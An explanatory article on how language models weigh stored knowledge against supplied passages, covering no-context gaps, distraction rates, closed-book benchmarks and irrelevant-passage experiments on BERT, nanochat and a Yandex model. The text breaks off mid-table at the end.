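# Parametric knowledge and context reliance: how language models answer when the passage is missing, incomplete or misleading

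## Stored knowledge, supplied passages and how they are compared

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which come to store many facts. If a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*, the model will usually answer Christopher Nolan, even without a source. If the user pastes a film encyclopedia's entry above the question, the model can also take the name from the entry. Researchers call what a model can state from its weights its parametric knowledge, and the text supplied with the question its context.

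When a model's stored knowledge and the supplied passage agree, it hardly matters which one produced the answer. The source matters when the passage is off-topic, lacks the fact in question or states it wrongly, and also when the passage is right but the stored knowledge is out of date. To study these situations, researchers ask a model a question with no passage, ask it again with a passage chosen to create one of them, and compare the answers.

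This matters in practice because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A retriever turned the question into a vector too and picked the chunks that matched it best. A language model then received the question and those chunks and generated the answer. An operator can update such a system by replacing the collection of passages, without retraining the model.

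However, models can still use stored knowledge when they are given retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer. A system that could only copy from its passages would have answered none of these correctly.

### The conditions

The table below lists the usual conditions for one question, "Who directed *The Dark Knight*?" It assumes the user wants the true answer and has not told the model to stick to the passage. The question and the medieval poetry example come from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026).

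| Condition | Text supplied with the question | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | Nothing | "Christopher Nolan" if the model has stored the fact, otherwise "I don't know" |
| Gold | "Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*." | "Christopher Nolan", stored or not |
| Insufficient | "The director of *The Dark Knight* went on to make *Inception*." | "Christopher Nolan" if stored knowledge fills the hole, otherwise "I don't know" |
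| Irrelevant | "Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*." | The same as with no passage |
| Random | A paragraph on medieval poetry, picked by chance | The same as with no passage |
| Misleading | "Steven Spielberg directed *The Dark Knight*." | "Christopher Nolan", with a note that the passage disagrees; a model that has not stored the fact has little ground for doubt |

In most rows, the ideal response depends on what the model has stored. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, therefore separate the questions each model answers correctly without a passage from the rest. They expect the true answer alongside an irrelevant passage only for the questions the model already answered correctly. Many older datasets label a question and its passage "unanswerable", but whether that label is right depends partly on the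 model, since one model may have the answer in its weights and another may not. They admit that their test of what a model knows is rough, because it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. On four-option multiple choice, blind guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on average.

The borders between rows also move from study to study. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, call a passage relevant only if it logically entails an answer, so a paragraph about the right film that never names the director counts as irrelevant. They separate such "hard" irrelevant passages from "easy" ones on another topic altogether, which is roughly the difference between the irrelevant and random rows above. (Whether a passage is sufficient is a separate judgement, about whether it holds enough for a definite answer.)

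Scoring methods also vary. When the passage is irrelevant, *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a model credit for repeating the answer it gave without a passage. A model that answers "Ridley Scott" both times gets full marks, even if that answer is wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure stability, but it does not measure accuracy.

### The no-context gap

The no-context gap is the simplest summary of a comparison. It is a model's accuracy with a passage minus its closed-book accuracy, which is its accuracy on the same questions without a passage. A positive gap means the passages helped on balance.

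To see what goes into it, sort the questions by their two results. Some are right both times and some are wrong both times. Some turn from wrong to right, and the remainder turn from right to wrong. Closed-book accuracy counts the questions that are right both times plus those the passage will lose. Accuracy with the passage counts the questions that are right both times plus those the passage gains. Subtract the first figure from the second and the questions that are right both times cancel:

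no-context gap = (share of all questions that turn from wrong to right) − (share of all questions that turn from right to wrong)

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, apply the same identity to a RAG system before and after its search index grew. Of 800 paired answers, 34 changed from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong, a net loss of 12 correct answers, or 1.5 percentage points.

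For example, a model that always gives an answer might get 600 of 1,000 questions right with no passage. If an irrelevant passage makes it lose 90 of those 600 and gain 50 of the other 400, it gets 560 right. The gap is 56% − 60% = −4 points, which is also the 5% gained minus the 9% lost.

Researchers often report two other rates from the same counts. The distraction rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, here 90/600 = 15%. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct, here 50/400 = 12.5%. It is tempting to subtract one from the other, but the result, −2.5, has no meaning, because the rates have different denominators. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, give the same warning about their own measures. To get back to the gap, weight each rate by the share of questions it applies to:

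gap = (1 − closed-book accuracy) × correction rate − closed-book accuracy × distraction rate

= 0.4 × 12.5% − 0.6 × 15% = −4 points

The gap depends heavily on the model's closed-book accuracy. If that accuracy falls from 60% to 40% and both rates stay the same, the gap becomes 0.6 × 12.5% − 0.4 × 15% = +1.5 points. The irrelevant passage now appears to help, even though the model is as distractible as before. With these rates, the gap changes sign at a closed-book accuracy of about 45%.

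The size of the gap can therefore depend almost entirely on the choice of questions. *TILES* (2026) tested frontier models on business tasks. On tasks whose facts could not have been in the models' training data, the models scored about 23% without context, and retrieval added 64.3 points. On control tasks, they already scored about 96% without context, so retrieval could add at most about 4 points, and it added 0.5.

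Some of the 50 gains from an irrelevant passage in the worked example are luck, because many systems do not always give the same answer to the same question. When Ning and Li sent identical prompts and passages to a DeepSeek model twice, about 11% of the paired answers on Natural Questions differed in meaning. Random changes like these tend to cancel in the gap, but not in the distraction rate, which starts from answers that were right without a passage, lucky guesses included, and counts only losses. Experimenters can measure this effect by asking each question twice without a passage and counting how many right answers go wrong the second time. Answers can also change while the score stays the same. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) relabelled the options on 50 reasoning questions, and GPT-4o still got 39 right only because five gains offset five losses.

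### What makes a comparison fair

Both accuracies must come from the same model on the same questions, or the cancelling step above fails. Lewis and colleagues report 44.5% on Natural Questions for their RAG system and 34.5% for T5-11B, which answered from its weights alone. The ten-point difference is not a no-context gap, because the two systems differ in model as well as in access to Wikipedia. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters, while the generator in the RAG system has 400 million. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner design, in which each of six models answers 959 multiple-choice questions under eight arrangements of passages. The wording and the order of the options stay fixed, and every condition is a new request, so earlier passages cannot affect later answers.

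Even then, distraction rates are hard to compare across models. Each rate covers only the questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. If one model answered 600 questions correctly and another answered 300, a rate of 15% for both would be measured on different sets of questions, which are probably not equally hard.

The instructions must also be comparable, and it is easy to break this requirement without noticing. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects. The model got 83.7% right with no passage, 77.6% with retrieved passages, and 0% with three true but off-topic passages. The prompt used with passages included an instruction to answer only from them and otherwise to reply "Not enough information", and the model declined to answer every time the passages were off-topic.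 The no-passage prompt instead included an instruction to use its own knowledge. Fasolino notes the mismatch, which is hard to avoid because "answer only from the context" makes no sense when there is none. The 0% therefore measures how strictly the model follows an instruction. It is a poor measure of distraction, and the 83.7-point drop from the no-passage score does not show that irrelevant text wiped out the model's stored knowledge.

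Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of prompt wording by giving fifteen systems passages edited to support a wrong answer. One prompt told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even when they appeared mistaken, and the other let the model overrule them. With the same questions and passages, the first prompt raised the misleading rate (the share of initially correct answers that a false passage overturns) by 10.9 to 13.5 points on average, depending on the dataset.

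The way around the problem is a single prompt that makes sense in every condition. Ning and Li's prompt asks for a short answer from the model's own knowledge and any supplied evidence, warns that the evidence may be irrelevant, and permits the reply "UNKNOWN". Under that prompt, passages from a general web collection lowered accuracy from 17.6% to 15.1% on Natural Questions and from 68.25% to 63.75% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Those gaps, −2.5 and −4.5 points, are a long way from −83.7. (The low scores on Natural Questions owe something to exact-match scoring, which can fail a correct answer for being wordy.)

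Wrong answers also need to be counted separately from abstentions. In the example of 1,000 questions, the irrelevant passage might make the model more cautious, so that it answers "I don't know" to 270 of the 440 questions it does not get right. Accuracy would still be 56% and the gap would still be −4 points, but false answers would drop from 400 to 170, which would be an improvement for many users.

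It is also a mistake to look only at false answers. Wang and colleagues tested an instruction to use only passages that apply to the question and to abstain otherwise. When passages were true but did not apply, for example because they were about the wrong year, the instruction roughly halved how often the models gave the wrong answer those passages suggested. Most of the change came from extra abstentions, and the models also gave fewer correct answers when they had the gold passage. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining answers together, which seems sensible.

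### When the model should follow the passage

A user who asks for an answer from a document alone wants the model to rely entirely on the context. Suppose a teacher pastes in a pupil's essay and asks who, according to the essay, directed *The Dark Knight*. If the essay names Steven Spielberg, that is the right answer, even though Christopher Nolan directed the film. Similarly, a question about the notice period in a particular contract should be answered from that contract, even if a different period is usual.

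A model should also favour the passage when its stored facts are out of date. Its weights stop changing when training ends, so they don't reflect later changes in office-holders, prices or medical advice. Shaier and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data had Barack Obama as the current US president and which then receives a passage that contradicts this. They conclude that a relevant passage should always take priority over stored knowledge. Li and colleagues also rank relevant context above stored knowledge, and they rank stored knowledge above irrelevant context.

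A false passage and an update can look the same to the model, because both are fluent, on topic and in conflict with what is stored in its weights. Researchers can therefore score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Hagström and colleagues change a sentence to say that Obama was born in France instead of Hawaii, and credit the model for answering "France". Zhou and colleagues would count such a switch as the model being misled. Either scoring is defensible if the researchers state which user they have in mind, but always following the passage seems safe only where somebody has already checked the passages.

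Ideally, a model would at least defer to a passage more on facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes a test of this with static facts, facts that change over time and disputed facts. Altered passages instead swayed models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that do.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) held the facts constant and varied the task. Told to answer from memory alone, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored answer and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Told to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored answer than when the two agreed. The model therefore relied on the passage too much in the first task and too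 little in the second, and a single score for context reliance would have averaged the two failures together.

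## Answering with no passage

The no-context gap is only as reliable as the closed-book accuracy it is calculated from. To measure that accuracy, researchers ask a model questions without a passage and check its answers. The score is hard to interpret because a model can guess correctly by luck, or answer wrongly even though its weights hold the fact.

### From missing words to exam questions

One of the earliest closed-book tests, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), used sentences with a missing word instead of questions. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). The strongest model they tested was BERT, which Google had trained to restore hidden words, so sentences like "Dante was born in ___" suited it well. They wrote one sentence template for each relation, such as place of birth, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words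 for the blank. A fact counted as known if the right word came first.

With no source text, the larger version of BERT put the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. A conventional extraction program got 33.8%, but it was given sentences stating the facts and generous help with matching names. BERT did far better on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals (74.5%), than on relations where both sides can have several partners (24.3%).

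Some of BERT's score probably required no knowledge of the subject, though. Petroni and colleagues calculate that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%. Names also contain clues. For example, an Italian-sounding name suggests an Italian birthplace. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of such tests, cites later work in which BERT guessed LAMA answers from shallow cues in the wording.

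Petroni and colleagues' scores aren't a strict bound in either direction on the facts a model has stored, because an unlucky template lowers the score and guessing raises it. They describe the scores as a lower bound, since another template might have brought out a fact that theirs missed, and some of their results support this. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, a close second. Across the Wikidata facts, the right word was in the top ten about 60% of the time.

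Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested T5, a Google model that generates free text, on ordinary questions. They trained it further on questions and answers from each dataset, without the accompanying documents, and compared the task to a closed-book exam. On TriviaQA's official test, accuracy rose from 29.1% for the version with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for the one with 11 billion. Additional training on restoring names and dates removed from Wikipedia sentences raised the larger model's accuracy to 60.5%. On Natural Questions, their best model scored 35.2%, against 41.5% for the best retrieval system in their comparison.

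The automatic scoring understated T5's accuracy, however. Roberts and colleagues read 150 Natural Questions answers that had been marked wrong and found that only 62% were real errors. In 20 cases T5 had worded the right answer differently, for example by giving an actor's full name where the answer key had "kate mulgrew". In another 20 the key lacked a correct alternative, and 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or a particular article. Correcting for these problems gave an accuracy of 57.8%. Roberts and colleagues expect retrieval systems to be less affected. If so, strict matching makes the gap between answering with and without a passage look larger than it is, because a model that copies from a passage tends to reproduce the wording in the key.

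### Famous subjects, obscure subjects and selective retrieval

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that whether larger models can answer trivia accurately without passages depends on how well known the subject is. They turned Wikidata facts of 16 types into a set of about 14,000 questions called PopQA, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They then tested ten models without any further training.

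On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored about 16%, and GPT-3 davinci-003, a far larger OpenAI model, scored 19%. Nearly all the benefit of size was on questions about popular subjects. Even these low scores may include some guessing. The models did well on questions about countries however obscure the subject was, and they often answered questions about colours with a common one, such as red.

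Mallen and colleagues then added the top Wikipedia paragraph retrieved by Contriever to each prompt. For GPT-3 (davinci-003), the paragraph turned 17% of all questions from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. By the identity in the previous section, the no-context gap is 17 − 10 = +7 points, which matches the gain they report, though 27% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The model got about 35% of questions right with no passage, so adding the paragraph made more than a quarter of its correct answers wrong.

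The losses came mostly from failed searches. The paragraph contained the right answer for 42% of all questions, but for only 14% of those where it turned a correct answer wrong and 88% of those where it turned a wrong answer correct.

Retrieval helped with obscure subjects and could do harm with famous ones because, as a subject's popularity falls, accuracy from memory drops faster than accuracy with retrieval. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time from memory and 70% of the time with a retrieved paragraph, because the search sometimes fails. Retrieval then lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. If the model's accuracy from memory is only 15%, the same imperfect search helps a lot. Below some level of popularity, the model is more accurate with retrieval than without it.

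Mallen and colleagues built a rule around that crossing point, which they called Adaptive Retrieval:

1. For each type of question, try different popularity thresholds on a development set and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.
2. If a new question's subject falls below the threshold, retrieve a paragraph.
3. Otherwise, let the model answer without one.

The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with having davinci-003 write its own background passage before answering. Selective retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by as much as half. Small models gained little because their weights held so few reliable facts that, under the rule, they retrieved almost every time.

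The rule uses only popularity and doesn't account for the quality of the retrieved paragraph. Always choosing the better of davinci-003's answers with and without retrieval would give an accuracy of about 52% (35% + 17%), compared with about 42% for always retrieving. Getting closer to 52% would require judging the passage as well as the question.

### Closed-book scores in 2025 and 2026

TriviaQA has become fairly easy for large models. The table gives closed-book scores from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on one of its models. All six models are base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. Each prompt included five worked examples, and another language model judged the answers. WikiWebFacts is Yandex's own set of short Russian questions, drawn from encyclopedias and search queries.

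| Base model | Total parameters | TriviaQA (English) | WikiWebFacts (Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion | 89.8% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| Alice AI LLM | 235 billion | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 83.5% | 70.2% |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | 71.4% | 62.4% |

Nemotron beats AliceAI-Foundation by almost 11 points on the English questions and trails it by almost 14 on the Russian ones. Yandex wrote the Russian test and used its factual benchmarks to guide development, so AliceAI-Foundation's lead there deserves some caution. Still, a model's closed-book accuracy clearly depends on whose facts are in the test, and a later section describes regional differences in what models know about companies too.

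As on the control tasks in *TILES*, high scores leave little for a passage to add. Nemotron could gain at most 10.2 points on TriviaQA from perfect passages, while bad ones could cost it up to 89.8. That makes TriviaQA useful for measuring distraction and poor for measuring the benefit of retrieval. (Yandex ran a distraction test of its own, which the next section covers.)

Researchers have responded to the easy datasets with harder ones. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on which GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%. The set had flaws, including wrong reference answers and 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 cleaner questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on these in September 2025, with an F1 score (explained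 below) of 55.6%.

A second hard test, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reported an accuracy of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 55.8%, Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6% and GPT-5 mini 16.0%. These models are about a year old, so the scores are not a current ranking.

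The scores are also low because the questions were chosen to be hard. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong, and Cheng and colleagues kept questions that were hard for a group of open models. A score of 55% on such a set doesn't mean that a model gets nearly half of ordinary factual questions wrong.

The same leaderboard includes a test with a search tool, on which GPT-5 mini scored 67.9%, 52 points above its closed-book score. The two tests use different questions, so this difference is not a no-context gap.

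### Accuracy and willingness to guess

Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of the FACTS Parametric questions correctly, but that figure doesn't show how many of the other responses were wrong answers and how many were abstentions. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will also get a higher accuracy score than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified therefore sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The F1 score then combines two figures, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. If C is the number of correct answers, A the number attempted and N the total number of questions, it simplifies to:

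F1 = 2C / (A + N)

A model that attempts all 1,000 questions and gets 450 right has an accuracy and an F1 of 45%. A more cautious model that attempts 600 of them and gets 400 right has an accuracy of 40%, but its F1 is 800/1,600 = 50%. It also gives 200 false answers, compared with 550 from the first model.

F1 reduces the reward for guessing without removing it. One more attempt with probability p of being right adds p to C on average, and adds 1 to A. This raises the score whenever p is greater than C/(A + N), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 55.6%, the threshold is 27.8%, so a model could improve its score with guesses that are wrong seven times out of ten. If a test instead gave a point for each right answer, took one away for each wrong answer and gave nothing for an abstention, guessing would raise the score on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. How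 cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

### Stored but not recalled

A model may get a closed-book question wrong because training never stored the fact, or because the fact is in the weights but the question fails to bring it out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

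One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether the model had stored this fact, the researchers showed it the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a direct question. The model gave eight responses to each prompt, without reasoning first. The researchers counted the fact as stored if, in at least one version, more than half of the gradable responses were correct.

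To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions about the fact, each worded differently. Two followed the order of the text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). They counted the fact as known only if the model passed the same majority test on all four.

By these definitions, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering. For small models, the main problem was storage. Gemma 3 had stored only 15% of the facts in its 1-billion-parameter version and 77% in its 27-billion-parameter version.

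This changes the interpretation of the PopQA results. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively, a gap of more than 21 points. So large models now seem to struggle with obscure subjects mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored, at least for subjects with a Wikipedia page.

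The claim that models cannot retrieve up to a third of the facts they hold depends partly on how storage and recall are defined. A fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as recalled only after four out of four. Calderon and colleagues argue that reproducing a fact once is evidence of storage, whereas real knowledge shouldn't depend on how a question is asked. That is reasonable, but many users only ever ask in one direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when only forward questions were counted, and 74% when only reverse questions were counted.

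The storage test could also be too generous, because 100 words of an article may be enough for a good guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that were hard to guess. They also found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models optimized for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that failed the storage test. This gap suggests that the test was not mostly picking up lucky guesses. But they concede that inference from related facts could explain part of the gap, so the 95–98% is a good estimate rather than an exact count.

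Yandex found more empty shelves when it investigated its own training data. Its researchers searched the web for pages that helped with its benchmark questions and checked whether the training corpus contained them. Of the most useful pages, 41% had never been collected and filters had thrown out another 24%. The two findings can both be right. Calderon and colleagues used only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include, while Yandex looked at the wider web. (A missing page doesn't prove a missing fact either, since other pages may state it.)

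However, training on a page is not always enough for a model to answer questions about it from memory. In a separate experiment, Yandex kept the source pages fixed and varied how often and in what form their facts appeared in training. Mixing the original texts with rewrites and question-answer pairs raised accuracy by 6.9 points over repeating the originals, from a starting point of 59.5%.

The difference between storage and recall matters for experiments with passages. The article text in the storage test lacked the answer, yet it helped models produce answers they could not give when asked the question alone. So when a passage without the answer turns a wrong response into a right one, it may have helped the model recall something stored in its weights. A gold passage can also prompt recall, which makes it hard to say how much of a correction comes from reading.

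### Questions that need no source

A correct answer is even weaker evidence that a model read the passage if the model could have given the same answer without it. If a model names Christopher Nolan both with and without an article on *The Dark Knight*, the answer doesn't show whether it used the article. Such a question can still show that a passage makes the model's answer worse, but not that the model uses a correct passage.

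These questions are hard to spot by eye. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) contains 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, each built from facts in a documented source. In a sample of 50, a human reviewer could answer about 12% without the source, while a panel of three language models judged about 83% answerable without it. Khudov attributes the gap to the models having absorbed a lot of wine knowledge in training. A model may therefore be able to answer from memory a question that a person would have to look up.

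Khudov used the panel to divide the set into 1,601 questions answerable without a source and 1,665 that he calls contextual. All 16 model configurations did better on the first group, by 32.6 points on average. Both groups appear to be closed-book tests, one easier than the other, because Khudov says that each model sees a question with its four options and replies with a letter, and he doesn't mention giving it any source text. The paper is therefore misleading when it presents the gap as a contrast between closed-book and source-grounded performance. Some gap was also bound to appear, because language models had picked the first group as questions that language models can answer.

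The supposedly contextual questions don't isolate reading either. Without the source, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's o3 got about 70% of them right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The source might raise their scores, but the only way to find out is to test the same models on the same questions with it included.

The multiple-choice format probably helps the models too. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions, which are harder than forward ones when a model must produce the answer itself, were generally no harder when the model could choose from a list. Seeing the right answer among the options seems to reduce how much the model has to recall. This may also be why reasoning made no clear difference for three of the four model pairs on the wine questions, although it helped models recover many facts in the Wikipedia test.

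Questions about facts too new or too private to be in the training data avoid much of this, and *TILES* used such questions for its business tasks. Another option is to test each model without the source first and keep only the questions it gets wrong. One attempt is not enough, because a lucky guess would remove a question the model cannot really answer. Repeating each question with the options in a different order would catch most of these guesses.

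## An irrelevant passage against no passage: BERT, nanochat and Yandex's model

If a passage contains nothing that helps answer a question, a model should be as accurate with it as without it. Its no-context gap should be zero, and so should its distraction rate, since the passage gives it no reason to change a right answer. Researchers tested this on BERT in 2020 and on two models in 2026: nanochat, a small open model, and a large model from Yandex. BERT lost almost no accuracy, nanochat lost a little, and Yandex's model at first lost about a third of its score. The models' training and the way each team built its prompts each explain part of the difference.

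### BERT and next-sentence prediction

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, went back to LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test from the previous section, and put a short text next to each sentence. They tried four kinds of text:

- An oracle passage is the Wikipedia snippet that comes with the fact in LAMA. It often contains the answer.
- A retrieved passage is the top paragraph from a search of Wikipedia.
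- A generated passage is five sentences that another language model wrote in reply to the question.
- An adversarial passage is the snippet for a different fact of the same type. A sentence about Dante's birthplace might come with a snippet about where somebody else was born.

The table shows the results for the larger version of BERT on T-REx, the part of LAMA with about 34,000 Wikidata facts. The last two columns are shares of all questions.

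| Text added | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | – | – |
| Adversarial | 31.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Generated | 31.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Retrieved | 43.1% | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| Oracle | 62.6% | 34.0% | 3.6% |

The adversarial passages lowered accuracy by only half a point, and Petroni and colleagues call BERT very robust on this basis. But BERT had only 32.3% of the answers right to begin with, so losing 3.7% of all questions means losing about 11% of its correct answers. That is a noticeable distraction rate. The gap hides it because almost as many wrong answers became right. (BERT ranks the candidate words in the same order whenever it receives the same input, so these changes aren't the sampling noise that affects chat models.)

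Petroni and colleagues also split the changes by whether the passage contained the answer, which is useful because a search often returns a paragraph that is on topic but lacks the answer. Retrieved paragraphs that contained the answer improved 14.0% of outputs and worsened 2.4%, while those that lacked it improved 3.2% and worsened 3.9%. So BERT could sometimes use related text to reach an answer that the text didn't state, but all of the net benefit of retrieval came from paragraphs that contained the answer.

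Petroni and colleagues suggest that the adversarial passages did so little damage because of a second task in BERT's training. Besides restoring hidden words, BERT was trained on next-sentence prediction, in which it received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second had followed the first in the original document or came from somewhere else. A separator divided the two stretches, and a label on every word showed which one it belonged to. The researchers hypothesize that when BERT classifies two stretches as unrelated, it makes little use of one to fill a blank in the other. It would then filter out irrelevant passages without any training in question answering.

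Several results support their hypothesis. When they joined the question and the adversarial passage into a single stretch, the average loss across LAMA grew from 0.5 points to 12.4, about 41% of BERT's score. In its next-sentence predictions on T-REx, BERT classed only 14% of the adversarial passages as continuations, compared with 90% of the retrieved ones. The more likely it rated a passage to be a continuation, the more the passage changed the probability it gave to the right answer. RoBERTa, a similar model trained without next-sentence prediction, was more vulnerable to adversarial passages, and separating the question from the passage helped it much less.

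The hypothesis seems plausible but has not been proven, because the evidence is mostly correlational and RoBERTa differs from BERT in more than this one task.

A cleaner test would compare two copies of BERT that differ only in whether their training included next-sentence prediction.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the filter detects whether two texts belong together, not whether one answers the other. BERT classed 97% of the generated passages as continuations, and those passages lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. BERT is therefore more robust to passages about the wrong subject than to passages about the right subject that lack the answer. This robustness also doesn't carry over directly to current chat models, which generally read the passage and the question as one stream of text and aren't trained on next-sentence prediction.

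### nanochat and its open training data

For most models, outsiders can't check whether the training data contained the answer to a question. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, got around this with nanochat, a family of small language models whose pre-training text is public. It consists of about 97 million educational web documents. They sorted questions by whether those documents answered them:

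1. Search the documents and take the 100 best matches for the question.
2. Keep the matches that contain the exact text of the answer.
3. Have another language model read 256 words on either side of that text and decide whether it really answers the question.

The third step matters because a document can contain the answer by coincidence. One question asks who won last year's NCAA women's basketball, and the answer is South Carolina. A document about a team's loss to South Carolina contains the name but doesn't answer the question.

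By this procedure, the training data supported 66.2% of the questions from Natural Questions and 70.9% of those from SQuAD, a set of questions written about Wikipedia passages. Without a passage, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered only 0.8% of the unsupported questions from Natural Questions and 1.5% of those from SQuAD, which suggests the sorting worked well.

The model cannot always answer a supported question. Without a passage, the version in the distractor test, also with 1.9 billion parameters, correctly answered 22.6% of the supported questions from Natural Questions and 16.9% of those from SQuAD. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate without a passage when the answer appeared in more than fifty training documents as when it appeared in at most five.

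For the distractor test, Gu and colleagues took the best-matching document that lacked the answer and cut a random 200-word snippet from it. With only that snippet, accuracy as judged by a language model fell by 3.2 points to 19.4% on Natural Questions and by 1.5 points to 15.4% on SQuAD. Measured by exact matching, it fell by 4.6 and 3.1 points.

The loss of 3.2 points is 14% of the answers the model had right. The distraction rate is at least that high and, as with BERT, could be well above it, because Gu and colleagues report only the net change. The snippets were probably quite mild distractors, because a random 200 words from a long document can have little to do with a question even when the document as a whole matches it closely.

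They then combined the answer passage with one, two or four distractors and varied the order. On Natural Questions, the model scored 49.2% with the answer passage alone. When the answer passage was farthest from the question, adding one distractor lowered accuracy to 44.7% and adding four lowered it to 37.8%, which is still 15 points above the model's accuracy with no passage.

The position of the answer passage also affected accuracy, which was highest when the passage came directly before the question, after all the distractors, and lowest when it sat between distractors. This agrees with earlier findings that models use material in the middle of a long prompt less well. Putting the most promising passage last could therefore improve a RAG system's accuracy, provided the search system ranks passages well enough to identify it.

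Stored knowledge seemed to help even when the model had a good passage. Given SQuAD's original passages, the same nanochat model got 74.0% of supported questions right and 68.0% of unsupported ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that stored and supplied knowledge complement each other. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't rule out that supported questions are easier to read or concern more familiar subjects.

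### Yandex's two prompts

Yandex found a larger effect while teaching its model to handle long documents. Long natural texts are scarce, so its researchers generated many training questions to be answered from supplied documents. Scores on standard long-context tests rose, but when the synthetic data consisted only of such questions, the model relied too heavily on whatever documents it received. This would be a problem in a search product, where many of the retrieved documents are irrelevant.

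To measure the problem, they built two prompts for each test question:

1. Choose a factual question, and retrieve documents that are related to it but don't contain its answer.
2. Generate four other questions that those documents do answer, along with their answers.
3. For the no-context prompt, list the four questions and answers, then ask the test question.
4. For the with-context prompt, list the same four questions and answers, each with its supporting documents. Then give the answer-free documents and ask the test question.
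5. Send both prompts to the same model and compare its accuracy.

Using the same examples in both prompts is a good precaution, since a model without later assistant training needs examples to show it what kind of answer to give. The model scored 30–40% lower with the irrelevant documents than without them. After Yandex added training questions with irrelevant context, the drop shrank to 10%.

These are relative losses, so the number of percentage points lost depends on the starting score. For a model that scores 60% without context, a 30–40% loss is 18–24 points, leaving 36–42%, and a 10% loss is 6 points, leaving 54%. The table puts all three experiments on the same scale, assuming a starting score of 60% for Yandex's model.

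| Model and questions | No passage | Irrelevant passage | No-context gap | Relative loss |
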